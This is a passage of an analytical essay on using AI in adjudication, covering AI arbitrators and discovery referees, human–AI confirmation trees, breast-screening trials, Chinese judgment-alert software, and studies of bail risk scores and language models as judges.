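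In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based on that party's papers alone, using the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. The association hopes that trying it will make parties less sceptical. It could also discourage some of them, because a party that loses even on its own papers has a strong reason to refuse the AI Arbitrator. The remaining cases would then be those in which both sides expect to win, and these may be harder than average.

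### An AI referee for discovery disputes

In *The agentic referee*, the California trial judge Karin Schwartz (2026) proposes an AI-first process for discovery in which the parties do see the decision. In the supplier's lawsuit, the owner might request five years of her emails and accounts, and she might refuse some requests. A motion over such refusals can involve dozens or hundreds of separate disputes. In the department Schwartz ran until recently, the first available date for any motion was more than four months away.

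Under her proposal, both sides would agree to submit the motion to a legal AI system that the court had vetted for this work. The AI would receive what the judge ordinarily gets: the complaint, the motion with its exhibits and itemised list of disputes, the opposition and the reply. It could not look for facts outside this record and could rely only on legal sources that people can verify. It would then write a proposed ruling with reasons for each request.

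Both sides would receive exactly what the AI produced, and either could object to any part. The judge would use her own judgment to decide the contested parts. Federal courts handle a magistrate judge's report in much the same way, but here software would write the report, and only with the parties' consent. Schwartz bases her model on a California procedure that lets parties refer a dispute to a human referee.

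She leaves some matters with a human judge at every stage, such as sanctions that punish a party by ending the case or deciding an issue. She also limits the process to parties who have lawyers and are of roughly equal capacity. This limit is sensible, but it excludes the self-represented litigants who cause much of the pressure on the courts. They would benefit only indirectly, if judges spent the time saved on cases in which one side has no lawyer.

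Schwartz offers this as an idea for a pilot, and no court is known to have tried it. She also admits a legal difficulty, because California requires court policies to make judges take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material they use. She thinks it may be enough to vet the tool, let both sides challenge its work and decide every objection afresh. But if judges must verify the whole ruling before the parties see it, they will effectively have to decide the motion first, and most of the saving will be lost.

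### Reviewing every case, or only when someone objects

The association pays a human to review every award, while Schwartz would have the judge review only what a party contests. Schwartz's approach can take much less time. If a discovery motion contains 120 disputed requests and a judge needs ten minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 20 hours. If the parties object to ten of the proposed rulings, reviewing those takes less than two hours.

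Much of that work moves to the parties. Lawyers for both sides now have to read all 120 proposed rulings, and their clients pay for it. They will probably read faster than a judge because they wrote the requests and the refusals, and they have a stronger reason to look for mistakes. The saving also depends on lawyers objecting selectively. If objecting is free, a lawyer may object to every ruling her client lost, and the judge then receives nearly the whole motion plus new arguments. Schwartz expects objections to only a handful, but nobody has tested this. A court could discourage weak objections by making a party pay the other side's costs when its objection fails.

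Germany has long used review on objection for ordinary debts. Under its code of civil procedure, a creditor can apply on a standard form for an order for payment, and the courts process the applications by computer. The software checks the form, but nobody examines whether the debtor owes the money, and the order states this. The debtor has two weeks to object. An objection ends the fast procedure, and either side can then ask for an ordinary lawsuit. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, and the debtor has two more weeks to contest it.

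This is much simpler than the other two systems. The software applies fixed checks and doesn't weigh evidence, so we can't use the procedure to judge the quality of AI decisions. It does show how much depends on the person who receives the order. If the supplier used it to claim her invoices three months too late, the owner could defeat her claim by objecting and raising the time limit. If he left the letter unopened, he would lose a good defence without any human having considered it.

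Review on objection therefore misses errors that hurt people who don't object because they don't understand the ruling, can't afford a lawyer or never received the papers. It also misses errors that neither side minds. An AI might propose that the supplier hand over emails containing her customers' private details, and both lawyers might let this pass because neither represents the customers. Small errors also remain when correcting them would cost more than they are worth.

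A human who reviews every case can catch all of these, even if nobody complains. But she is less able than the parties to notice what the draft leaves out, such as the email on page 170.

The two checks would work well together. The association could show the parties the draft award for a few days before the arbitrator signs it, much as the Riverside appeal court sends out its tentative opinions. The supplier could then challenge the AI's reading of the email, and the arbitrator would still have to review the parts nobody contested. The losing side would use those days to reargue the whole case, but a page limit would help, and the delay seems worthwhile because the award is so hard to change afterwards.

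### A lean across many cases

Neither check is good at finding an AI that leans slightly towards one side. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from Kleros, a platform that settles disputes with crowdsourced jurors, describe giving language models the same files and instructions for 99 customer complaints against a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results.

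The researchers then ran the same cases through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. It reached the same result as its predecessor in 88 of the 99 cases, but ten of the eleven decisions that changed now favoured the company instead of the customer, raising the company's share of wins from 86% to 95%. The newer version required more proof from the person making the claim. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The older version found strong signs of fraud. The newer one found the company's defence weak but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

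The sample is small and comes from one company, and Kleros has a commercial interest in the panels of deciders that the article recommends. But the disputed card payment still illustrates the problem well. A careful arbitrator could reasonably sign either decision, so reviewing each draft would not reveal the shift. Objections wouldn't reliably reveal it either, because some customers who lost would object under either version, and most wouldn't bother over $60.

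Finding such a lean requires comparing results across many cases. Before each change of model, the association could run the new version on a fixed set of old disputes and publish how often claimants won under each version. Telling the parties which version drafted their award would also help. The current rules specify which edition of the rules governs a case, but not which version of the model does.

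## What if the human and the AI decide separately and are then compared?

In this arrangement, the judge rules on the restaurant owner's motion without seeing the AI's ruling, so it can't anchor her. The court then compares the two rulings.

Agreement between a judge and an AI is also more informative when they decide separately. If the judge signs an AI draft that dismisses the supplier's suit, she may have read the email and thought it too vague, or she may have signed without checking because she had nine more drafts to sign that afternoon. If she and the AI reach the same result without any contact, the court knows that each reached it from a separate reading of the file. When one of them makes a mistake, the other will often disagree, and the court will know which file to look at again.

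Comparing separate decisions works only if the judge keeps AI out of her own reading of the case. If she asks a chatbot for a timeline and the court's AI system is built on the same model, she has probably picked up some of that system's mistakes. Many judges already use such tools, so a court would have to prohibit this explicitly.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

The court also needs a rule for disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested one called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person answers the question, and that answer is final. At least one human therefore always chooses the final answer, and neither human sees the AI's.

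The judge and the AI each decide whether to dismiss the suit on the restaurant owner's motion. If both say yes, the suit is over. If the judge says no because of the email and the AI says yes, a second judge reads the file, and the second judge's ruling stands.

The researchers simulated the tree using ten datasets from earlier experiments in which people had answered both with and without an AI's advice. For each case they took every possible pair of unaided people, put the AI's answer between them, applied the rule and counted how often the result was correct. They compared this with how often people who had the advice were correct. The data covered more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets came from medicine, with dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists judging growths in videos of the bowel. In the others, people looked for deepfake videos, false headlines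 and fake hotel reviews, judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and predicted whether offenders would be arrested again.

The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. In four of the datasets, though, the range of plausible values includes no gain. The results for trained specialists are probably the most relevant to courts. The tree gained about 3 points with dermatologists in the larger skin cancer dataset and about 2 with experienced endoscopists. In the only legal task, laypeople recruited online read short descriptions of offenders and predicted rearrest.

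The gain arises because people who receive the AI's advice often reject it when it is right, which is surprising given how much of the worry about AI advice concerns people following it too readily. In 1,000 typical cases from these datasets, the person and the AI disagreed in about 340, and the AI was right in 210 of those. People who received the AI's advice adopted it in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong, which gives roughly 175 correct answers out of 340. Tiebreakers, who knew nothing about the dispute, sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong, which gives about 210 correct answers.

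So the people with advice lost more by ignoring good advice than they gained by ignoring bad advice. The same pattern appeared in every dataset, including three in which people recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. This is the judge-first rule, and its drawback seems to be that people stick to their first answer. Anchoring could still be a problem in courts, though, because a finished ruling with reasons and citations is much harder to resist than a one-word label beside a photograph of a mole.

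The tree still usually did better than AI advice when the AI explained its answers. It was ahead in 11 of 16 further comparisons, about level in two and behind in three. All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, which unaided people identified correctly only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was close to guessing. The tiebreaker's skill mattered in other tasks too. People did slightly worse in the tree than with AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the weakest third, but 6 to 17 points better when the tiebreaker came from the strongest third. A court could therefore give this role to its most experienced judges, since most cases would never reach them.

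### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Let *h* be the chance that a human decides a case correctly and *a* the chance that the AI does. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a case that fools the judge is no more likely than any other to fool the AI. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The judge and the AI are both right, which has probability *h* × *a*.
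- The judge is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right, which has probability *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h*.
- The judge is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right, which has probability (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*.

Adding these gives *h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*. Both judges would get the case right with probability *h*², and then the AI's answer makes no difference. Exactly one of them would be right with probability 2*h*(1 − *h*), and then the AI's vote decides. The tree gives the same result as a majority vote between two judges and an AI, but it uses the second judge only when her vote could change the outcome.

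Suppose that judges are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, that their errors are independent, and that a second judge decides when the first judge and the AI disagree. The first judge and the AI agree on the right answer in 72% of cases and disagree in 26%. The second judge decides 80% of those disagreements correctly, so the court is right 92.8% of the time and uses an average of 1.26 judges per case. If a third judge replaced the AI, the court would be right 89.6% of the time and use an average of 2.32 judges per case. With judges this accurate, combining them with the AI is better than using the AI alone until the AI is right about 94% of the time.

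In practice, the judge's and the AI's mistakes are rarely independent. Both read the same papers, and if the supplier's lawyer forgot to quote the email in his brief, both may miss it. An AI trained on past rulings may also have learned the habits of the judges who wrote them. Suppose judges still average 80% and the AI 90%, but the cases the AI gets wrong are hard for people too. Each judge gets only half of those cases right, and five in six of the rest.

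| Out of 1,000 motions | One judge alone | Tree, independent errors | Tree, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rulings | 800 | 928 | 900 |
| Motions that need a second judge | 0 | 260 | 200 |
| Wrong rulings on which the judge and the AI agreed | – | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong rulings by the second judge | – | 52 | 50 |

With shared errors, the tree is exactly as accurate as the AI alone, even though the court has used 1,200 judge decisions. The court would also struggle to notice the problem, because it would see fewer disagreements, which looks like an improvement, while the number of mistakes that nobody re-examines more than doubled. The assumed rate of one half is not pessimistic, since the tiebreakers in the ten datasets caught only 47% of the AI's errors when the first person had been right.

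*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, measured shared errors directly in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, geopolitical forecasting and rearrest. It used Cohen's kappa, a score for how much more often two deciders agree than chance would produce. In five of the six, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's, which makes an AI useful as one of the three votes. For rearrest, the AI's answers were slightly closer to people's than people's were to each other. In all six datasets, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions, but less accurate than the AI alone.

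Courts can adjust the tree. Most AI models of this kind produce a probability, and someone has to choose how high it must be to count as a yes. A court that thinks wrongly ending a suit is worse than wrongly letting one continue can have the AI vote to dismiss only when it is very confident. More dismissals will then go to a second judge. At the extreme, the AI always votes to continue, and no suit ends unless two judges agree to dismiss it.

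The yes-or-no form fits courts less well. A motion that challenges three claims requires three decisions, and if the judge and the AI disagree on each 26% of the time, independently, they will disagree on at least one in about 59% of such motions. The second judge could decide only the disputed claim, but she might still have to read most of the file. The tree also leaves out the reasons for each decision. If the judge dismissed the supplier's suit because the email was too vague, and the AI dismissed it because it missed the email, the rule would count this as agreement.

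### Second readers in breast screening

Under the tree, a court that now assigns one judge to each motion would need more judge time, while a hospital that already uses two people for every decision would need less staff time. The best tests of an AI that takes over part of the second reader's work come from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software estimated the risk in each examination. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read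 those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers as they read.

The AI group did better on most measures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44.2%. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come from calling back more healthy women.

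The trial's main question was about missed cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. Sánchez adds that nobody measured deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

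The radiologists in this trial worked with the AI's help, which could have anchored them. Nobody compared a separate AI verdict with theirs, so the trial didn't test independent decisions. The AI mostly determined how many people would look at an image. Because the AI group received the sorting and the detection support together, we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from each. A court could copy the sorting by letting software choose which motions get a second judge, but then only one judge would see a motion that looked routine because its summary omitted the email.

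Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with an AI's. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that each centre's rules sent to arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other reviewed every case in which either reader recommended calling the woman back. The decisions in the study didn't affect the women's care.

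The AI version was no worse at finding cancers or at clearing healthy women. It halved the number of ordinary readings, or cut it by 46% after allowing for images the AI couldn't handle. But arbitrations rose by 53% overall, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. The team estimated that reading time fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on old records tend to underestimate the extra arbitration work, which also applies to the tree's figures.

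Human arbitrators removed most of the AI's lead in detecting cancers that later appeared between screenings. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of these cancers, against 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Some of these decisions were reasonable, because in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the tumour, the AI had pointed to the wrong place. Arbitration also spared nearly 4,000 women without cancer a recall. Still, human arbitrators will tend to reject an AI's correct findings when they can't see the evidence themselves.

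What the tiebreaker knows may also matter. In Warren's study, the arbitrators knew their cases were in arbitration, and they rated the AI's assessment. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes Danish screening practice, in which the arbitrator can see both earlier decisions and may be one of the two readers who disagreed. The tree's tiebreaker sees neither decision. A judge acting as tiebreaker would probably want to read the two conflicting rulings, and they would help her, since one of them would lead her to the email. But she might then give the AI's ruling too much or too little weight, and the figures for blind tiebreakers would no longer apply to her.

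Hospitals can also discover their mistakes more easily than courts can. Warren and colleagues could count the missed cancers because the women came back with them over the next 39 months. If the judge and the AI both wrongly dismiss the supplier's suit, the court will learn about it only if she can afford to appeal.

### Software that checks the judge's ruling

The comparison can also happen after the judge has drafted her ruling. China has gone furthest with this. The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some Chinese courts had tried to develop, which compared a judgment with earlier ones from a national database and flagged it if it differed significantly from those in similar cases. China Justice Observer explains that guidelines also require judges to search for similar cases themselves, but only in four circumstances, because they don't have time to do it in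 every case. One is when the judges on a panel disagree about the law and plan to refer the question to a larger body within the court.

Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork and documents that when the software flags a draft, the judge has to justify the departure to the court's leadership before she can go ahead. Some platforms also propose a correction automatically. Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. The paper gives no figures for how often the alerts appear or how often judges give way, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the incentive to conform is clear.

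Suppose that most suits over invoices this old end in dismissal. A judge who finds the email and lets the supplier's suit continue may get an alert and have to explain her ruling to her superiors, while a colleague who misses the email and dismisses the suit gets no alert. The software detects unusual rulings, but an unusual ruling may be the only correct one. Ferrari and colleagues note that China's system for finding similar cases can also draft judgments. A judge who signs a draft modelled on those cases is unlikely to trigger a warning.

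There is a case for such checks. Two suppliers with the same email should get the same answer, and a judge who drifts towards one side can't see it from her own cases, just as a reviewer reading single drafts couldn't see that the newer version of Claude was turning against the cryptocurrency exchange's customers. Papagianneas, in *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, found that Chinese scholars discuss smart courts in terms of consistency and supervision as well as efficiency and fairness. Developers also report large time savings. Xu and colleagues, in a Chinese engineering journal cited by The Decoder, say that the court system's AI cut judges' average workload by more than a third and saved 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021. Over three full years, that is the full-time work of about 280,000 people, so the total probably includes time saved by lawyers and the parties. These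 figures don't measure whether the rulings got better.

The concern about judicial independence is partly about who controls the comparison. According to Luo, internal court authorities, rather than the law, often decide which cases count as similar. Whoever sets that definition can steer thousands of rulings without giving any judge an order. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person." The Decoder reports that Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, objected that the system limits judges' discretion and gives less weight to their own judgment, experience and training.

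Luo acknowledges that Chinese judges had little independence from the Party to lose, but he sees their freedom to reason for themselves in ordinary cases shrinking. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues think that other countries should take note, because enthusiasm for governing by algorithm and attacks on the authority of courts may be connected. A government that wanted more obedient judges would find an alert system useful, and could honestly describe it as a way to treat like cases alike.

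Zhang Jun, the head of China's Supreme People's Court, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). His warning is hard to reconcile with a procedure that requires judges to explain themselves only when they depart from the software's comparison.

A court could keep the comparison and remove most of the pressure by changing who receives the alert. If only the judge saw it, she could reopen the file, confirm that the email explains the difference and sign. A court that wanted a firmer check could send the flagged file to a second judge of equal rank, who would rule without knowing what the first judge or the software had concluded. It should mix in some unflagged files so that the second judge couldn't guess why a case had reached her. The court could also use those files to estimate how many unflagged rulings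 are wrong, which it can't learn from the alerts.

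## Do judges decide better with AI advice?

American courts have given judges computed advice in criminal cases for more than twenty years. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, or how severely to sentence an offender, often receives a risk score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. These scores provide the best evidence on how advice affects judges, because researchers can often check later what the person did.

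The tools are much simpler than the software in the Los Angeles pilot. Most are older statistical scores that add up points for factors such as age and past convictions. The review *Man and machine* found only one tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that relied on modern machine learning. None of these tools produces arguments for its score, so the findings may not carry over to language models.

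### Three questions about one tool

In *Man and machine*, Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how accurate an AI tool is, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better with its advice. They compare these to the stages of drug testing, in which a drug must be safe, then beat a placebo or the current treatment, and then help patients in a large trial.

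Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen released person who reoffended got a higher score than one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. One research review put six common pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73, which means they rank a pair like this correctly about two times in three. Counting correct predictions would be misleading, because if 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that always predicts good behaviour is right 95% of the time but identifies no reoffenders.

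A court can't tell from an AUC of 0.7 whether the tool does better than its judges. A judge sees things that the tool doesn't receive, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and some of these help her predict. She also reacts to things that don't help, such as a defendant's manner or her own tiredness.

Even a tool that beats judges may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. A tool that is worse than judges overall could still help them if it catches a kind of mistake they often make and they know when to follow it.

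### Why rulings are hard to score

Researchers can find out whether a defendant committed a crime after release, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Researchers can't assume that jailed defendants are like released ones with the same age and record, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the data. D'Amour (2025) points out in the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

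Judges also pursue aims other than prediction. A judge may give a 19-year-old a light sentence because she thinks young people are less to blame, even if she knows they reoffend more often. Anyone who scores her only on reoffending will count this as a mistake. Bail is easier to study because in many places the law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will flee or commit a crime.

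The outcome measure can also be unreliable. Arrest records miss many crimes and depend on where police look for crime. Missed court dates are a better measure because courts record them directly.

These problems are worse in the food supplier's lawsuit because, unless there is an appeal, nothing that happens after the ruling will show whether "sort out what we owe" really acknowledged the debt.

### Replaying old bail decisions

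The best-known comparison between judges and an algorithm, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), used bail decisions from New York City. The study relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, which meant strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved. They can remove the ten defendants the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer people in the algorithm's group committed crimes, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

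In one simulation, an algorithm could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more crime. According to *Man and machine*, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people at every level of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge. They often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and were too hard on low-risk people who faced a serious one.

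A model that the researchers trained only to copy the judges' decisions also did better than the judges at reducing crime. The model applied the judges' usual reasoning every time, so its better results suggest that much of the judges' error comes from inconsistency.

These gains are large, but the simulation let the algorithm decide instead of having it advise judges. The algorithm was also more advanced than the scores most courts use. Rambachan reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He found that an algorithm should take over the decisions where judges make such mistakes. Whether it should take over every decision depended on how one weighs crime against jail.

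The tools look less impressive when compared with ordinary people. Dressel and Farid showed 400 people online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. As *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts, the participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a widely used commercial score. But they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges almost never do. In studies without this feedback, people did considerably worse.

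### One judge and 1,891 cases

The first randomised field trial of such a score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns these estimates into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or demand cash bail.

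Researchers randomly chose which hearings came with the assessment. A single judge held all of them, between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The software calculated a recommendation for every case, so they could count how often the judge's decision matched it even when the judge hadn't seen it.

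| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Score recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, so the advice raised agreement by less than six percentage points. Summaries of the study, including the one in *Man and machine*, usually mistake the 70% figure for how often the judge followed the recommendation. The judge demanded cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases both with and without the score.

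The score changed the judge's decisions only slightly, so it isn't surprising that the judge made about as many mistakes with it as without it. The differences were not statistically significant for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The score also made no clear difference within groups defined by race or sex, although *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, found hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men considered risky.

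Randomisation let the researchers reliably compare the number of mistakes in two groups without knowing what the people who faced cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Imagine two randomly assigned groups of 1,000 defendants. Both should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released on a signature bond, though nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 600 of these people on signature bonds in one group and 620 in the other, the judge must have demanded cash from about 20 fewer harmless people in the second group. The unknown number cancels out when the groups are compared, although the total number of mistakes in each remains unknown.

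Nobody let the score decide any cases alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Following the score would have led to cash bail in more than a third of cases, and to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were better than the score's if needlessly demanding cash is at least about a third as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge, but it is now an old model and had only a few facts about each person instead of a case file.

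James Greiner, one of the researchers, thinks the score was set too harshly, and the team argues that recalibrating it could fix this. That seems plausible, but it might not help the judge much. The team also found that it would have been best to show the judge the recommendation only for defendants with very high scores, but this would have reduced mistakes about new crimes by just one percentage point. The trial covered one judge and one tool, so another judge might well respond differently.

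### Which judges should override?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was an early adopter of risk scores. These judges see the algorithm's recommendation and often override it. A judge who prefers to release more people than the algorithm recommends isn't making a mistake in prediction, so the researchers compared each judge's results with those of an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants.

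On this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by overriding at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but in a sample of 62 judges that is only about six people, so any description of them is tentative.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have made better use of information that wasn't recorded. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict a lot. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey,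 the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the good judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The two groups had similar politics and experience, but the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results appear to contradict the Wisconsin trial, in which the judge did better than the score. This may partly be because the Wisconsin judge was one of the better judges. The tests also differ. The Wisconsin team evaluated the recommendations with their harsh cutoff, while Angelova and colleagues removed the cutoff's effect by matching release rates. A tool that ranks defendants well but recommends cash bail too often would fail the Wisconsin test but could pass the other one.

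Stevenson and Doleac studied a score that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Man and machine* reports their finding that judges often overrode it. Judges tended to be more lenient for reasons connected to age, marital status and employment, but black defendants received longer sentences than their scores indicated. If judges had always followed the recommendation, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. This estimate is rougher than Kleinberg's because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

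The influence of the Virginia score also declined over time, which is evidence against the fear that judges gradually stop thinking and follow the machine, at least when the machine produces a number. Across the wider research, these scores have had modest effects at most.

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the protection a recommendation gives judges, who can point to it if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. If so, advice can change decisions without telling the judge anything new, and a court could be wrong to treat changed decisions as a sign that its judges are learning from the tool.

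### Language models as judges

Research on language models has mostly compared them with judges rather than tested what happens when judges use them. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, and precedent had little effect on them. Precedent influenced GPT-4o and sympathy had little effect, as with law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran could not prompt the model to act more like the judges.

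Their next experiment used a question with a clearer right answer, taken from an earlier study in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct result in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 50%. AI models have improved considerably since then, so models courts could buy today probably do at least as well on a question like this.

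But 52% doesn't mean that judges get half their cases wrong. Posner and Saran note that some legal tests are flexible standards that let judges avoid an unjust result, so a departure may be deliberate. In his April 2026 lecture, Posner described AI's consistency as a possible weakness and asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. He also said that the reasons an AI gives may not be what led to its answer, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

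The restaurant owner's motion contains both kinds of question. Checking whether the supplier sued within four years requires counting, and an AI that never miscounts would do that better than a tired judge. The judge must also interpret whether "sort out what we owe" acknowledges the debt, and the experiment provides much less evidence about that kind of question.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that models proposed with the average of the judges' sentences for the same cases. All the models were closer to the average than the judges were. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but concludes that well-prompted models may sentence more accurately than judges. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that always proposed the judges' average sentence would get a perfect score on this test even if judges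 as a group were too harsh.

Language models also have a weakness that simple scores don't, because they read the lawyers' arguments and good arguments can sway them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, describes a simulation in which two AI advocates argued opposite sides of real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, while another AI judged. The 20 judge set-ups ranged from small to large models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers swapped the advocates around to see how much the quality of the argument mattered.

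The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge, and more than 90% in the most lopsided match-ups, according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). With perfectly even treatment, each side would have won half. Some of this advantage is legitimate, since a good judge can be moved by argument. The experiment used only AI judges, so it doesn't show whether human judges are harder to sway. Still, if the restaurant owner can afford better software than the supplier, an AI adviser's memo may favour him before the judge has read anything.

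### Legal work with a model's help

A few recent experiments have tested what happens when lawyers, law students or judges use a language model. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can make decisions more accurate. A court issues a default judgment for the side that sued when the other side never responds. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court's staff are usually the only people who check the creditor's papers. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

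The team audited 188 such cases in which the court had ruled for companies that buy old debts. Four percent had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a suit filed after the time limit, and another 10% should have ended in a smaller award. In 32%, the company should have had to correct its papers before getting a judgment.

The researchers then built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends an answer and links to the passage in the file that supports it. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that involve a lot of searching, with up to 62% fewer errors. Changing the defendant's name to suggest a different race or sex did not meaningfully affect the assistant's accuracy.

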